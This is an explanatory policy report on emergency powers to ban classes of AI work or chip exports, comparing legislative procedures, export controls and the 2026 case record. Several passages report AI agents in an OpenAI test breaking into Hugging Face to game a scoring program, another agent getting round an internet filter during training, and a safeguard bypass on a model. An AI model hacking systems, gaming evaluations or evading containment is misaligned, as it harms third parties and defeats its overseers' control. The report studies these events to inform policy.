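# Emergency executive powers to ban classes of AI development or chip trade

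## What would it mean for a minister to ban a whole class of AI or chip activity?

An emergency power to ban a class of AI or chip activity is a provision in a law that lets a minister, a president or the head of an agency prohibit a specified kind of activity by order, before the legislature has debated the particular case. The legislature decides in advance what sort of danger justifies an order, who may sign one and what it may forbid. If the danger appears, the executive specifies the details in the order.

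Governments already hold similar powers in other fields. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 has a list of banned drugs, which ministers can add to by order. UK Parliament's *Secondary legislation* gives the example of "legal highs", which ministers added after new information came in about their dangers. Once the order took effect, the ban applied to everyone, without ministers having to name any sellers.

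Legislators made this a practical question for AI when they introduced bills in 2026. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which targets AI systems able to overpower or evade the state's authorities. It would let a minister add to a list of forbidden AI research. In the United States, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system.

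### Class-wide bans, individual directions and other ways to stop

Those two bills contain different kinds of order. A class-wide ban prohibits a described kind of activity for everyone, while an individual direction applies to one named firm, site or AI system. The American bill provides for individual directions, which the Secretary may give after an incident, and only to "the covered entity at issue". ControlAI's draft contains a class-wide ban. Anyone who intentionally does research of a listed kind commits an offence, including people the government has never heard of.

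The difference matters most when knowledge spreads. Suppose a laboratory publishes a cheap way to train a dangerous model. A direction to that laboratory leaves every other laboratory free to copy the method, and officials would have to find the copiers one at a time. A class-wide ban covers all of them at once, at least on paper. It also covers people whose harmless work falls within the wording, and they have less chance to object than a firm that receives a direction, which can dispute the facts about its own system. A small company may learn of the ban only after it has taken effect.

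The distinction between banning a class of activity and restricting a particular company is less clear for frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Few companies can afford to build one, so a ban on "training any model above a certain size" might bind only three or four firms, and the minister could name them all. A minister could therefore use a generally worded ban to target one of them.

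A licensing regime requires everybody to get permission before starting an activity, and an official judges each application. This differs from either kind of order, where the activity is lawful until the ban closes it to everyone. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) describe a full American version, in which the government would track and license both the hardware for frontier systems and the creation of those systems, and would license their dissemination. They conclude that this would almost certainly take new legislation. Licensing would also take staff, forms and technical standards, whereas a ban needs little more than a signed order. An agency can also use licensing to ban an activity, by requiring a licence and refusing every application, and export controls on chips can work this way.

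A company can also pause voluntarily. This requires no statute and can begin within hours, since the people who see the warning signs have access to the machines. But the company can resume whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to pause.

Finally, a legislature can write the prohibition itself and leave no choice to a minister. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office outlines such a bill, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating. This approach has the strongest democratic authority but the least flexibility, because a danger that the drafters failed to foresee would require another act.

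### The points at which a ban can apply

Building an AI system takes several steps, and a ban can apply at any of them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) catalogue the possible interventions in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want governments to build the capacity for a coordinated halt and regard computing power, or "compute", as the main place to intervene.

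The chain starts with chips. Developers train large models on specialised processors made in a few dozen highly advanced factories. These processors are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. The same chip can help read hospital scans or design a weapon. One class a minister could ban is the export to a named country of any chip above a stated processing speed. A government could also ban manufacture. Barnett and colleagues sketch a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, and argue that rival states could easily check on one another because the factories are so large, costly and fragile. A production ban would limit growth in computing capacity but would not reduce existing capacity, because chips already in use would keep working.

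A developer without enough chips can rent time on someone else's. A minister could ban providers from renting more than a stated number of AI chips to any customer whose identity they have not verified. Enforcement depends on the data centre's owner, who can cut off a customer remotely but may know little about what the customer is computing. ControlAI's draft would therefore require designated providers to keep a register of their customers and, as far as they know it, what each customer is using the chips for.

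The next activity is training, in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold what the model has learned, and whoever has them can run it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and a bannable class might be every training run above 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the figure before the run begins, whereas nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments face no technical obstacle to setting compute thresholds now, but that capability thresholds still need significant work. A minister could also define the class by its purpose, as ControlAI's draft does in treating the automation of AI research by AI systems as a forbidden objective.

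After training, a developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A minister could ban, as a class, the release of weights for any model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon. Timing matters more at this step than at any other, because an order against publication is too late once copies are on thousands of private computers. A government that wanted to stop people from using the model would then have to search for the copies.

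Most users, however, reach a model through a company's website or app, while the weights stay on the company's machines. A minister could forbid companies to offer the public any system that can break into computer networks without human direction. Such an order can still work after launch, because the company can switch the service off. It may also be the only useful kind left once someone has trained a dangerous system. Barnett and colleagues point out that limits on training then come too late, and authorities have to control inference, the running of the finished model.

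The paper also lists research as a possible target. A government could prohibit particular lines of work on better algorithms, which let developers get more out of the chips they already have. This would be far more intrusive than a rule about hardware. The supporting measures the paper lists include surveilling researchers' computers and tracking key researchers' locations.

### Who would sign the order

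In most legal systems, such an order is delegated legislation, meaning binding rules that the executive makes under a power granted by statute. According to *Delegated Legislation*, a guide by the Hansard Society, a British body that studies Parliament, such rules make up most of the United Kingdom's general public law. Unlike an act of Parliament, they are subject to judicial review, so a court can set aside an order that goes beyond the power granted by the statute.

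In a Westminster system, where ministers sit in parliament and answer to it, the power normally belongs to a minister. In Britain the parent act also sets how much say Parliament has over each order. The four main procedures for this differ greatly in speed.

| Procedure | When the order can take effect | Parliament's part |
|---|---|---|
| Draft negative | After 40 days, when the minister signs | Consent follows unless Parliament rejects the draft within the 40 days |
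| Made negative | On signature, though by convention 21 days after Parliament receives it | The order stands unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days |
| Draft affirmative | After a debate and vote, normally four to six weeks | The Commons, and usually the Lords, must approve first |
| Made affirmative | On signature | The Commons, and usually the Lords, must approve within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days, or the order lapses |

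The made affirmative procedure is for emergencies. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* notes that ministers used it for the coronavirus lockdown in England and Wales. The lockdown rules were class-wide bans in the sense used here, since they forbade kinds of conduct to a whole population. ControlAI's draft specifies the affirmative procedure for additions to its list of forbidden research. In the ordinary form of that procedure, a new ban would wait some weeks for a vote, so ministers might not be able to use the draft's broad power quickly.

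Parliamentary approval is a weaker check than the table suggests. Members can almost never amend an order, so they must accept or reject an overbroad ban as a whole. They very rarely reject one. By June 2022, the Hansard Society had counted 16 rejections since 1950, and none by the Commons since 1979, though the count omits any orders that ministers dropped or softened because they expected opposition. The approval period also excludes any time when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days. A minister who signs an order on the first day of a long summer recess could therefore keep it in force for the whole recess and four more weeks before anyone votes.

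The American equivalents of ministers sit outside the legislature. Congress gives some powers to the president and others to agency heads. Bullock and colleagues list both sorts among the laws that might apply to AI, including presidential sanctions powers that depend on an economic emergency and export rules that the Commerce Department administers. An agency making a general rule must ordinarily publish a proposal and invite comments, although the Administrative Procedure Act lets it skip this step for "good cause". To overturn an order or rule, Congress generally has to pass a law, which the president may veto. So while a British order under the made affirmative procedure lapses if Parliament doesn't approve it, an American one tends to stay in force if Congress does nothing, unless the parent statute contains an expiry date.

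In the European Union, this power is split between EU institutions and member states. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can adopt "delegated acts" that supplement or amend a law, but either the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block them. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits these acts to the non-essential elements of a law, so the legislature would have to settle the core of any AI ban itself. The Commission can also adopt "implementing acts" under the supervision of a committee of national officials. Where the parent law allows it, an urgent implementing act applies at once, normally for no more than six months. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security, and national authorities decide on export licences. A sudden ban on security grounds might therefore come from a national government,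 such as the French or Dutch, sooner than from the Commission.

### Six choices that every such power must settle

Whatever the country, the drafters of a power like this have to decide six things.

- Trigger: the facts or findings that must exist before anyone may use the power. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident that has already occurred. A power meant to prevent the first disaster would have to rest on a forecast, and so on thinner evidence.
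- Class: the words that mark off the banned activity from everything else. They can refer to a number (chip speed, training compute), to what a system can do, or to what its developer is trying to achieve.
- Decision-maker: who signs, and whether that person must first consult anyone or obtain a second signature.
- Duration: how long an order lasts. A sunset is a date on which the order lapses unless someone renews or approves it. The AI Kill Switch Act sets none for its shutdown orders.
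- Review: who can overturn the order, how soon, and whether it stays in force in the meantime. Legislatures and courts are the usual reviewers. Some powers also let the target ask the decision-maker to think again.
- Enforcement: how officials would discover a breach, and what they could do about it. Penalties in the 2026 bills run from daily fines to life imprisonment, but a heavy sentence deters little if nobody can see the activity.

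The six choices depend on one another. Legislators might accept a loose trigger if orders are short and courts can act quickly, or a long-lasting ban if it covers a very narrow class. A gap in one choice can also weaken another. A 28-day sunset gives little protection if the minister may sign an identical order on day 29, and a right to go to court does little for a company that has to stay shut for a year before the hearing.

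## Why might a government need to act before the legislature can?

A minister who sees a danger can usually ask the legislature for a new law, so anyone who proposes an emergency power has to explain why that isn't enough. The usual explanation is speed, and it rests on three premises: a dangerous capability can appear while the legislature is away or busy, some of the resulting harm cannot be undone, and an ordinary law takes months or years. It also rests on an unstated assumption that someone in government learns of the danger early enough to use the time an emergency order would save.

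### Sudden capabilities and lasting harm

A model's abilities become clear only once it exists, so even a capability that grew gradually can surprise officials. In June 2026 a discovery by outsiders changed what officials had to worry about. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the method let the model find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them.

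Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that 100 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in an open letter that attacks run by AI would spread within months. Several signatories sell AI or security products, so the letter is weak evidence about the size of the threat. But if its timing is roughly right, the attacks would spread faster than most bills pass.

Still, even when the details of a danger are surprising, people have often foreseen the general kind. They had expected AI systems to become good at hacking, for example, and a legislature could have debated hacking in general well before any particular model became good at it. The first premise is therefore strongest for dangers that nobody had described in advance.

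The second premise matters because delay is most harmful when the damage cannot be repaired, as with deaths or the release of model weights. Most of the harm from cyberattacks so far has been expensive but recoverable. Miller's *Cyber security* reports that one attack cost the retailer Marks & Spencer about £300 million in profit and another shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month, but both companies resumed work. Supporters of an emergency power therefore have to argue from forecasts when they warn of irreversible harm from AI. This does not refute their case, since the power is meant to prevent the first such harm, but a minister would have to rely on judgement, with few precedents to guide it.

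### How long ordinary law takes

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would extend the security rules for essential services and their technology suppliers, gives a fair idea of how fast Parliament normally legislates. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists its third reading in the Commons on 16 June 2026 and its second reading in the Lords on 14 July. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

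The European Union took about as long over its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to its AI law. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and its ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In Washington, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

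The table compares these times with a breach in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. An agent here is a program in which a model carries out a long task by itself.

| Process | Start | Latest or final date | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Introduced 12 November 2025 | Commons considered Lords amendments 24 November 2026; not yet law | 377 days |
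| EU Digital Omnibus, with its ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Commission proposal 19 November 2025 | Ban applies 2 December 2026 | 378 days |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | In committee 26 November 2026 | 126 days |
| Hugging Face: main attack | 8 July 2026 | 13 July 2026 | 5 days |
| Hugging Face: attack to disclosure | 8 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 8 days |
| Hugging Face: attack to attribution | 8 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 12 days |
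| Hugging Face: attack to OpenAI's announcement of a training pause | 8 July 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 41 days |

The European figure counts time from the proposal for the whole package. Legislators added the imagery ban later, so the ban itself took less time than the table shows.

Even after a statute passes, it may not have any practical effect right away. The American bill would give the Department of Homeland Security another 90 days to write its rules. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

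The British bill spent most of its time waiting. By early September 2026, almost 300 days after it was introduced, Parliament had debated it on about ten days. Nearly four months passed between the end of the Commons committee and the next debate, and the Commons then finished its remaining stages in a day. A legislature can move much faster when it puts a bill first. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in six days. Singapore's Parliament passed new rules for large data centres in October 2026 after a five-hour debate over two days, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*, although officials had drafted the bill beforehand.

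So the third premise describes how legislatures usually behave, with exceptions. A legislature can pass a statute quickly only if it is sitting or can be recalled, has a text ready and has a majority that agrees on it. Agreement alone doesn't guarantee speed. ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that France's National Assembly backed a law to put European cybersecurity rules into effect by 464 votes to 64 at first reading on 17 November 2026, when the country was already two years late.

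A government can also amend a bill that is already moving, as British ministers set out to do after the Hugging Face breach. On 12 October they said they would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Even with this suitable bill already before Parliament, they did not table an AI amendment until 19 October, 90 days after OpenAI publicly took responsibility. The amendment would only let the government gather information about incidents in which somebody lost control of an AI agent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would have to follow. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her, according to Miller.

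The time Parliament spent on the bill allowed for scrutiny. Companies, campaigners and public bodies sent the Commons committee 40 written submissions, and two Lords committees reported on the bill, one of which specialises in the powers that bills give ministers. An emergency order takes effect without such scrutiny.

### What an order could have done in July 2026

The breach began while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems so hard that its builders suspected some were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the main model was an unreleased research model and that the models ran under reduced safeguards. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the company's inquiry and a second one by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.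 About 1,200 agents used a file-sharing system as a makeshift message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make it accept those answers.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in hours, where a skilled human would have needed weeks, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The damage was small. The agents reached five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with hacking tests, according to Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The case is good evidence that AI systems can act faster than institutions, but it does little to show that they cause irreversible harm.

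A ban could have prevented the breach only if a minister had signed it before 8 July. There were warnings by then. OpenAI's staff later traced the events back to May, and the company has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But the signals were inside OpenAI's own systems, and its monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, so a minister would have had no reason to issue a ban, however broad the minister's powers were.

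The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. The House of Lords held its second-reading debate on the cybersecurity bill on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Peers did not return to the bill until 1 September. Disclosure, attribution and OpenAI's full report on 26 August all came between those two sittings, which supports the premise that events can move faster than a legislature's schedule.

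The best argument the Hugging Face breach provides for a class-wide power is that a government can use one before anyone knows which developer is responsible. Between 16 and 20 July, people knew that an autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face but not whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, had an internal alert on 19 July, and found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had done it. During those four days, a minister would not have known which developer to direct, but could have ordered every developer to stop hacking tests on models with reduced safeguards until somebody found the source. OpenAI would then have had to stop without knowing that its own agents were the source.

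The attack is still not a very strong case for acting before the legislature can. The worst of it was over, and an official outside OpenAI could not have known that it had started in a test. The minister would have had to guess which class of AI development to ban, and a bad guess could have hurt the victim, Hugging Face. Its security team needed an AI model to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events, but the safeguards on two of Anthropic's Claude models blocked the work because the logs contained live attack code. The team used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. A hasty ban on feeding such code to AI models would have stopped the investigation.

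OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). After that, the government could have dealt with the known source by issuing a direction to OpenAI alone. A wider order might still have been useful for other companies, since Anthropic later checked its own agents and found comparable incidents (Mondaq). Prosecution was also an option, and Schneier asks why nobody charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. But a prosecution comes after the event and would not have stopped another laboratory from running a similar test the next day.

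The companies did stop some of their work without an order. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got round an internet filter during training. OpenAI then imposed a much broader halt, which covered other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

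### A rule for deciding when to act

Whether speed justifies an order depends on how likely the danger is and what each kind of mistake would cost. A simple rule puts these together. The government should act by order if

p × H × d > (1 − p) × C × t

Here p is the chance that the class of activity is dangerous, H is the harm a ban would prevent each day, and d is how many days sooner an order can take effect than a statute. C is the daily cost of banning something harmless, and t is the number of days before a mistaken ban ends. The left side is the expected gain from acting early, and the right side is the expected loss from being wrong.

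Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even probability, p = Ct / (Hd + Ct), above which the order is worth making. With invented values of £100 million a day for H, 180 days for d and £20 million a day for C, early action against a real danger saves £18 billion, about sixty times the profit Marks & Spencer lost because of the attack on it. A mistaken ban lasting 28 days costs £560 million, which gives a break-even probability of about 3%. If the ban lasts a year, it costs £7.3 billion and the break-even probability rises to about 29%.

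The length of a mistaken ban therefore makes roughly a tenfold difference to how much evidence a minister needs. The lower figure assumes that officials discover a mistake and lift the ban after 28 days, but renew a justified ban until the statute replaces it on day 180. If nobody may renew the order, it avoids only 28 days of harm, and the break-even probability rises to about 17%. If ministers renew every order out of caution, thirteen in a row make a year-long ban, and the probability returns to 29%. A short sunset therefore reduces the evidence needed only if officials assess the evidence honestly when the order comes up for renewal.

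Other changes to the assumptions matter just as much.

| Assumption | Break-even p, mistake lasts 28 days | Break-even p, mistake lasts 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | 3% | 29% |
| Benefits lost under a justified ban also count | 4% | 34% |
| Daily harm is £25 million | 11% | 62% |
| Legislature could pass a law in 7 days | 44% | 91% |
| Daily harm is £10 billion | 0.03% | 0.4% |

The second row adds the omitted benefits that even a justified ban gives up, since a dangerous class of AI work may also be useful. If those benefits are worth C a day, the daily gain from the ban is H minus C, so a ban on something more useful than harmful never passes the test.

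The row for a seven-day law shows that an emergency power is very useful where lawmakers need six months to act but adds little where they can meet and vote within a week. The last row shows the rule's main weakness. Nobody can measure the daily harm from a catastrophe that has never happened, so a minister who assumes a high enough figure can justify almost any order on almost no evidence. In practice, the rule is more useful for identifying the assumption behind a decision than for making the decision.

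The rule also treats harm as a steady daily flow, but a release of model weights or a biological attack happens once, and acting a day late may prevent none of the harm. It assumes that everyone obeys the ban. If a ban stops only half of the dangerous work, H falls by half, and the break-even figures in the first row rise to about 6% and 45%. The damage from a mistaken ban may outlast the ban if a laboratory has moved abroad or a small company has closed. The rule also compares an order with doing nothing, when the government might have a less damaging option, such as a direction to one firm. For example, once OpenAI had contained its agents, a ban could prevent only the harm that OpenAI's own measures would have missed.

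### When a faster order would not help

In the Hugging Face breach, slow detection delayed the response more than the law did. OpenAI went about a week without knowing what its agents had done, and no emergency power would have shortened that week. Even after attribution, the facts emerged slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but gave no date. The report appeared 36 days after the company took responsibility and, as Forlini points out, still omitted the instructions the researchers had given the agents. A minister drafting a ban in late July would have struggled to identify which part of the test had made it dangerous.

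This suggests that a duty to report should come before a power to ban, or at least alongside it. A report would give ministers some basis for estimating p. Reports of near misses matter most, because they can come early enough for an order to prevent harm. Miller describes an agent at his company, HelmGuard, that tried to fetch secrets from live systems until the company's defences stopped it. Under the British bill, a company would report such an event voluntarily, if at all. The government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses. Better information doesn't remove the argument for speed, because a government that learns of a danger may still need a year to legislate.

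Another objection is that companies will stop on their own and will know better than officials what to switch off. The pauses of 2026 support this, and they started sooner than any statute could have. But OpenAI announced its August pause four weeks after it had attributed the breach, and a month later a second agent got out. Voluntary pauses leave less harm for a government order to prevent, especially in the first days, but they give less protection once the danger can spread to a developer that doesn't want to stop.

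A legislature could also act in advance by writing automatic triggers into a statute. The statute could require any developer whose system breaks into somebody else's computers to stop that kind of test until a regulator clears it. The stop would take effect at once, but lawmakers would have debated it beforehand, and no minister would choose the moment or the target. The British bill would do part of this by requiring regulated organisations to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours.

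Automatic triggers have two weaknesses, both evident in the events of July. First, the clock starts only when somebody notices the incident. A 24-hour deadline for OpenAI, running from 20 July, would have expired on 21 July, the day the company disclosed the incident anyway. Second, drafters have to foresee the case. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI took responsibility, covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast observes, the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. If legislators can miss an incident they have just read about, they will probably miss some that nobody has imagined yet. Automatic triggers suit dangers that a legislature can already describe, and the argument for leaving some discretion to a minister is strongest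 for the rest.

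## How do export controls let officials ban a class of goods or software within days?

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. They are the closest existing model for an emergency ban on AI development, because officials already use them to restrict a class of trade by order. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most of them. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau can add a product to a control list, restrict a particular use, or restrict a single company's exports by letter.

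### How a list entry becomes a ban

The Commerce Control List gives each kind of product a code, a technical description and a reason for control. An exporter matches its product to a description, checks the code against the country of destination, and applies for a licence if the regulations require one. Shipping without a required licence is an offence.

A list entry becomes a ban when officials refuse the license applications, and the regulations sometimes include notice of this in advance. eCFR's *Regional stability*, an online copy of one section of the American rules, warns exporters to expect refusal if they apply to ship parts made for the F-14 fighter. Officials can also loosen or tighten a control without changing the list, by changing how they judge applications. They did this for advanced chips in January 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License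 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

This arrangement has a big advantage over a flat prohibition because officials who describe the class too broadly can still grant licences to harmless buyers who apply, without rewriting the rule.

Governments usually add new items to their control lists slowly. Many of these items come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. The group decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a proposal. Agreement on sensitive technology has become much harder since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Once the members agree, each government must write the items into its own law. The members agreed on one set of changes in December 2019, and the United States adopted them about 15 months later, in March 2021, through the Federal Register's *Export Administration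 Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021).

Coordinating with other supplier countries is slower but produces a stronger control. When every major supplier adopts the same control-list entry, a buyer that one country refuses can't simply order from another. A government that acts alone can move within days, but its exporters may lose the sale to a foreign competitor while the buyer gets the goods anyway.

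### Controls that need no list entry

A catch-all control requires a licence for items on no control list, based on their end use or end user. For example, a company can normally ship ordinary industrial pumps without a licence, but it needs one if it knows that the buyer will use them to make chemical weapons. American rules count awareness that such a use is highly probable as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs.

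Officials can also widen this kind of control. In April 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* tightened the rules for China, Russia and Venezuela. The old rule for China covered products for military use, and the new one added products for military users. It applied only to items on a special list, which the Bureau lengthened at the same time, so it was narrower than a catch-all.

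A catch-all control fails when the exporter doesn't know what the buyer intends. Officials may know from intelligence, and they can act on it with an "is informed" letter. The Bureau tells a company that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk of reaching a forbidden use, and the company immediately needs a licence for them. Under several of the American provisions, officials can give this notice orally and follow it with a signed letter within two working days. They don't have to publish anything or disclose the intelligence behind the decision.

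Such a letter is an individual direction that binds only the company that receives it. In a concentrated market, a few letters can have nearly the effect of a class-wide ban, as they did in 2022 when the Bureau wrote to Nvidia and AMD about their best AI chips. But a competitor that receives no letter may keep selling and may not know that officials consider the trade dangerous, so a letter works best as a stopgap until the Bureau can publish a rule that covers everyone.

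### Rules that take effect before anyone comments

The Bureau can make a rule without first inviting comments, while most American agencies need good cause to do so. Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything done under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review.

The Bureau can therefore issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced one on 15 November 2026 to restrict remote access to AI chips. The rule took effect on publication four days later, and the public had until 19 January 2027 to comment, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

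Even this fast rule gave companies 30 days to complete shipments already on the way, subject to conditions. Data centres already serving the affected customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. An emergency order on AI could likewise stop new activity at once and give people time to wind down existing work safely.

Congress has little say before such a rule takes effect. The Act requires the president to notify one Senate committee and one House committee in advance and explain the reasons, but gives neither committee a veto. Congress can later strike down the rule through a special procedure in the Congressional Review Act, but the president can veto the attempt and will rarely want to cancel his own administration's rule.

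Courts also have a reduced role. A company can still argue that a control violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the Act. But it generally can't make the usual complaint against an American agency, that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning badly reasoned or unsupported by the evidence. That is probably the most important complaint against a ban based on a forecast, because the evidence is likely to be the weak point.

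### The temporary control on image-analysis software

Temporary classification puts an item that is not yet controlled on a control list for a limited time. The Bureau created its version in 2012, using codes known as 0Y521, in which a letter replaces the Y to show the kind of item, such as D for software. Commerce may add an item if the Departments of Defense and State agree that it would give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. The foreign policy ground is so loose that the need for three departments to agree is the stronger limit.

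A classification lasts one year. The Bureau may extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has asked an international body such as Wassenaar to adopt the control. An earlier draft set a limit of three years, but the final version, in the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), allows further extensions if the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau finds them in the interest of national security or foreign policy.

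On 6 January 2020 the Bureau used it on AI software that trains a neural network to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, and in point clouds (sets of measured points in space). For example, an analyst could mark vehicles in a few images, and the trained network would look for similar vehicles in others. Under the new code, 0D521, exporting the software to any destination except Canada required a licence, with an exemption only for some exports by or to the US government.

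The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) took effect on publication, 20 days after an assistant secretary signed it on 17 December 2019. The public could comment until 6 March, two months after the licence requirement began. The Bureau said that national security called for immediate control, but that it also wanted public comments.

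The definition was very narrow. A program had to do all four of these things to fall within it:

- give the user a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object, and of things that were not that object;
- adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples;
- train a deep convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition, on both sets of examples;
- use the trained network to find the object in geospatial imagery by matching rotation patterns.

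This left most image-recognition work alone, but a developer could also escape the control by removing the graphical interface.

Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), another law firm's account, distinguishes this control from the 2018 Act's process for emerging technologies, which requires a public comment period. Temporary classification let the Bureau act first and postpone the harder question of which kinds of AI deserve lasting control.

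The government submitted its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the pandemic prevented the group from formally meeting in 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) renewed the control in January 2021. Wassenaar members held only limited talks that year and did not discuss the proposal enough to decide. The Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) renewed the control again on 6 January 2022, extending it to 6 January 2023.

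The licence requirement would have expired without the second renewal, so the Bureau's claim that the renewal was "merely technical" and altered nobody's obligations is hard to accept. The Bureau also kept the 2020 wording of the four-part definition, two years after inviting comments.

The control then appears to have lapsed. The Bureau must publish any extension, and the amendment history in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the table from June 2026, ends with the renewal of January 2022. If it did lapse, the software became "EAR99" on 6 January 2023. This category covers products that are subject to the regulations but not described on the list, most of which can be exported without a licence. The table still lists the 0D521 entry with its old date, but that doesn't mean the control survives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* also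 still lists an entry for an epoxy whose date passed in November 2016.

The Bureau seems to have given no public reason for letting the control end. Other countries may have rejected it, the software may have become too common to control, or officials may have lost interest. The sunset did work in that the control ended when nobody acted to continue it. But the test for renewal was poor, because officials had to show only that they had submitted a proposal abroad, not that the software was still dangerous. An emergency power over AI that copied the time limit would need a better test.

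### British, European and Chinese powers

Britain's Export Control Act 2002 lets a minister control exports, electronic transfers of technology, technical assistance and some trade between foreign countries. The minister must normally act for a permitted purpose. These purposes include carrying out an international obligation and addressing harms listed in a schedule to the Act, such as threats to national security, regional instability, terrorism and abuses of human rights. Orders made for a permitted purpose usually stand unless either House of Parliament rejects them, and they need no expiry date.

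The minister may also impose a control for some other purpose, but the order must then end within twelve months and both Houses must approve it. A British power over AI could likewise let ministers act against dangers its drafters had not foreseen, in return for a shorter time limit and a stricter parliamentary vote.

Section 8 of the Act gives research limited protection. A minister may not use an order to restrict the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research, or the publication of information, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it has to. The minister makes that judgement when signing the order, but must consider researchers' freedom in doing so, and a court can examine the judgement afterwards.

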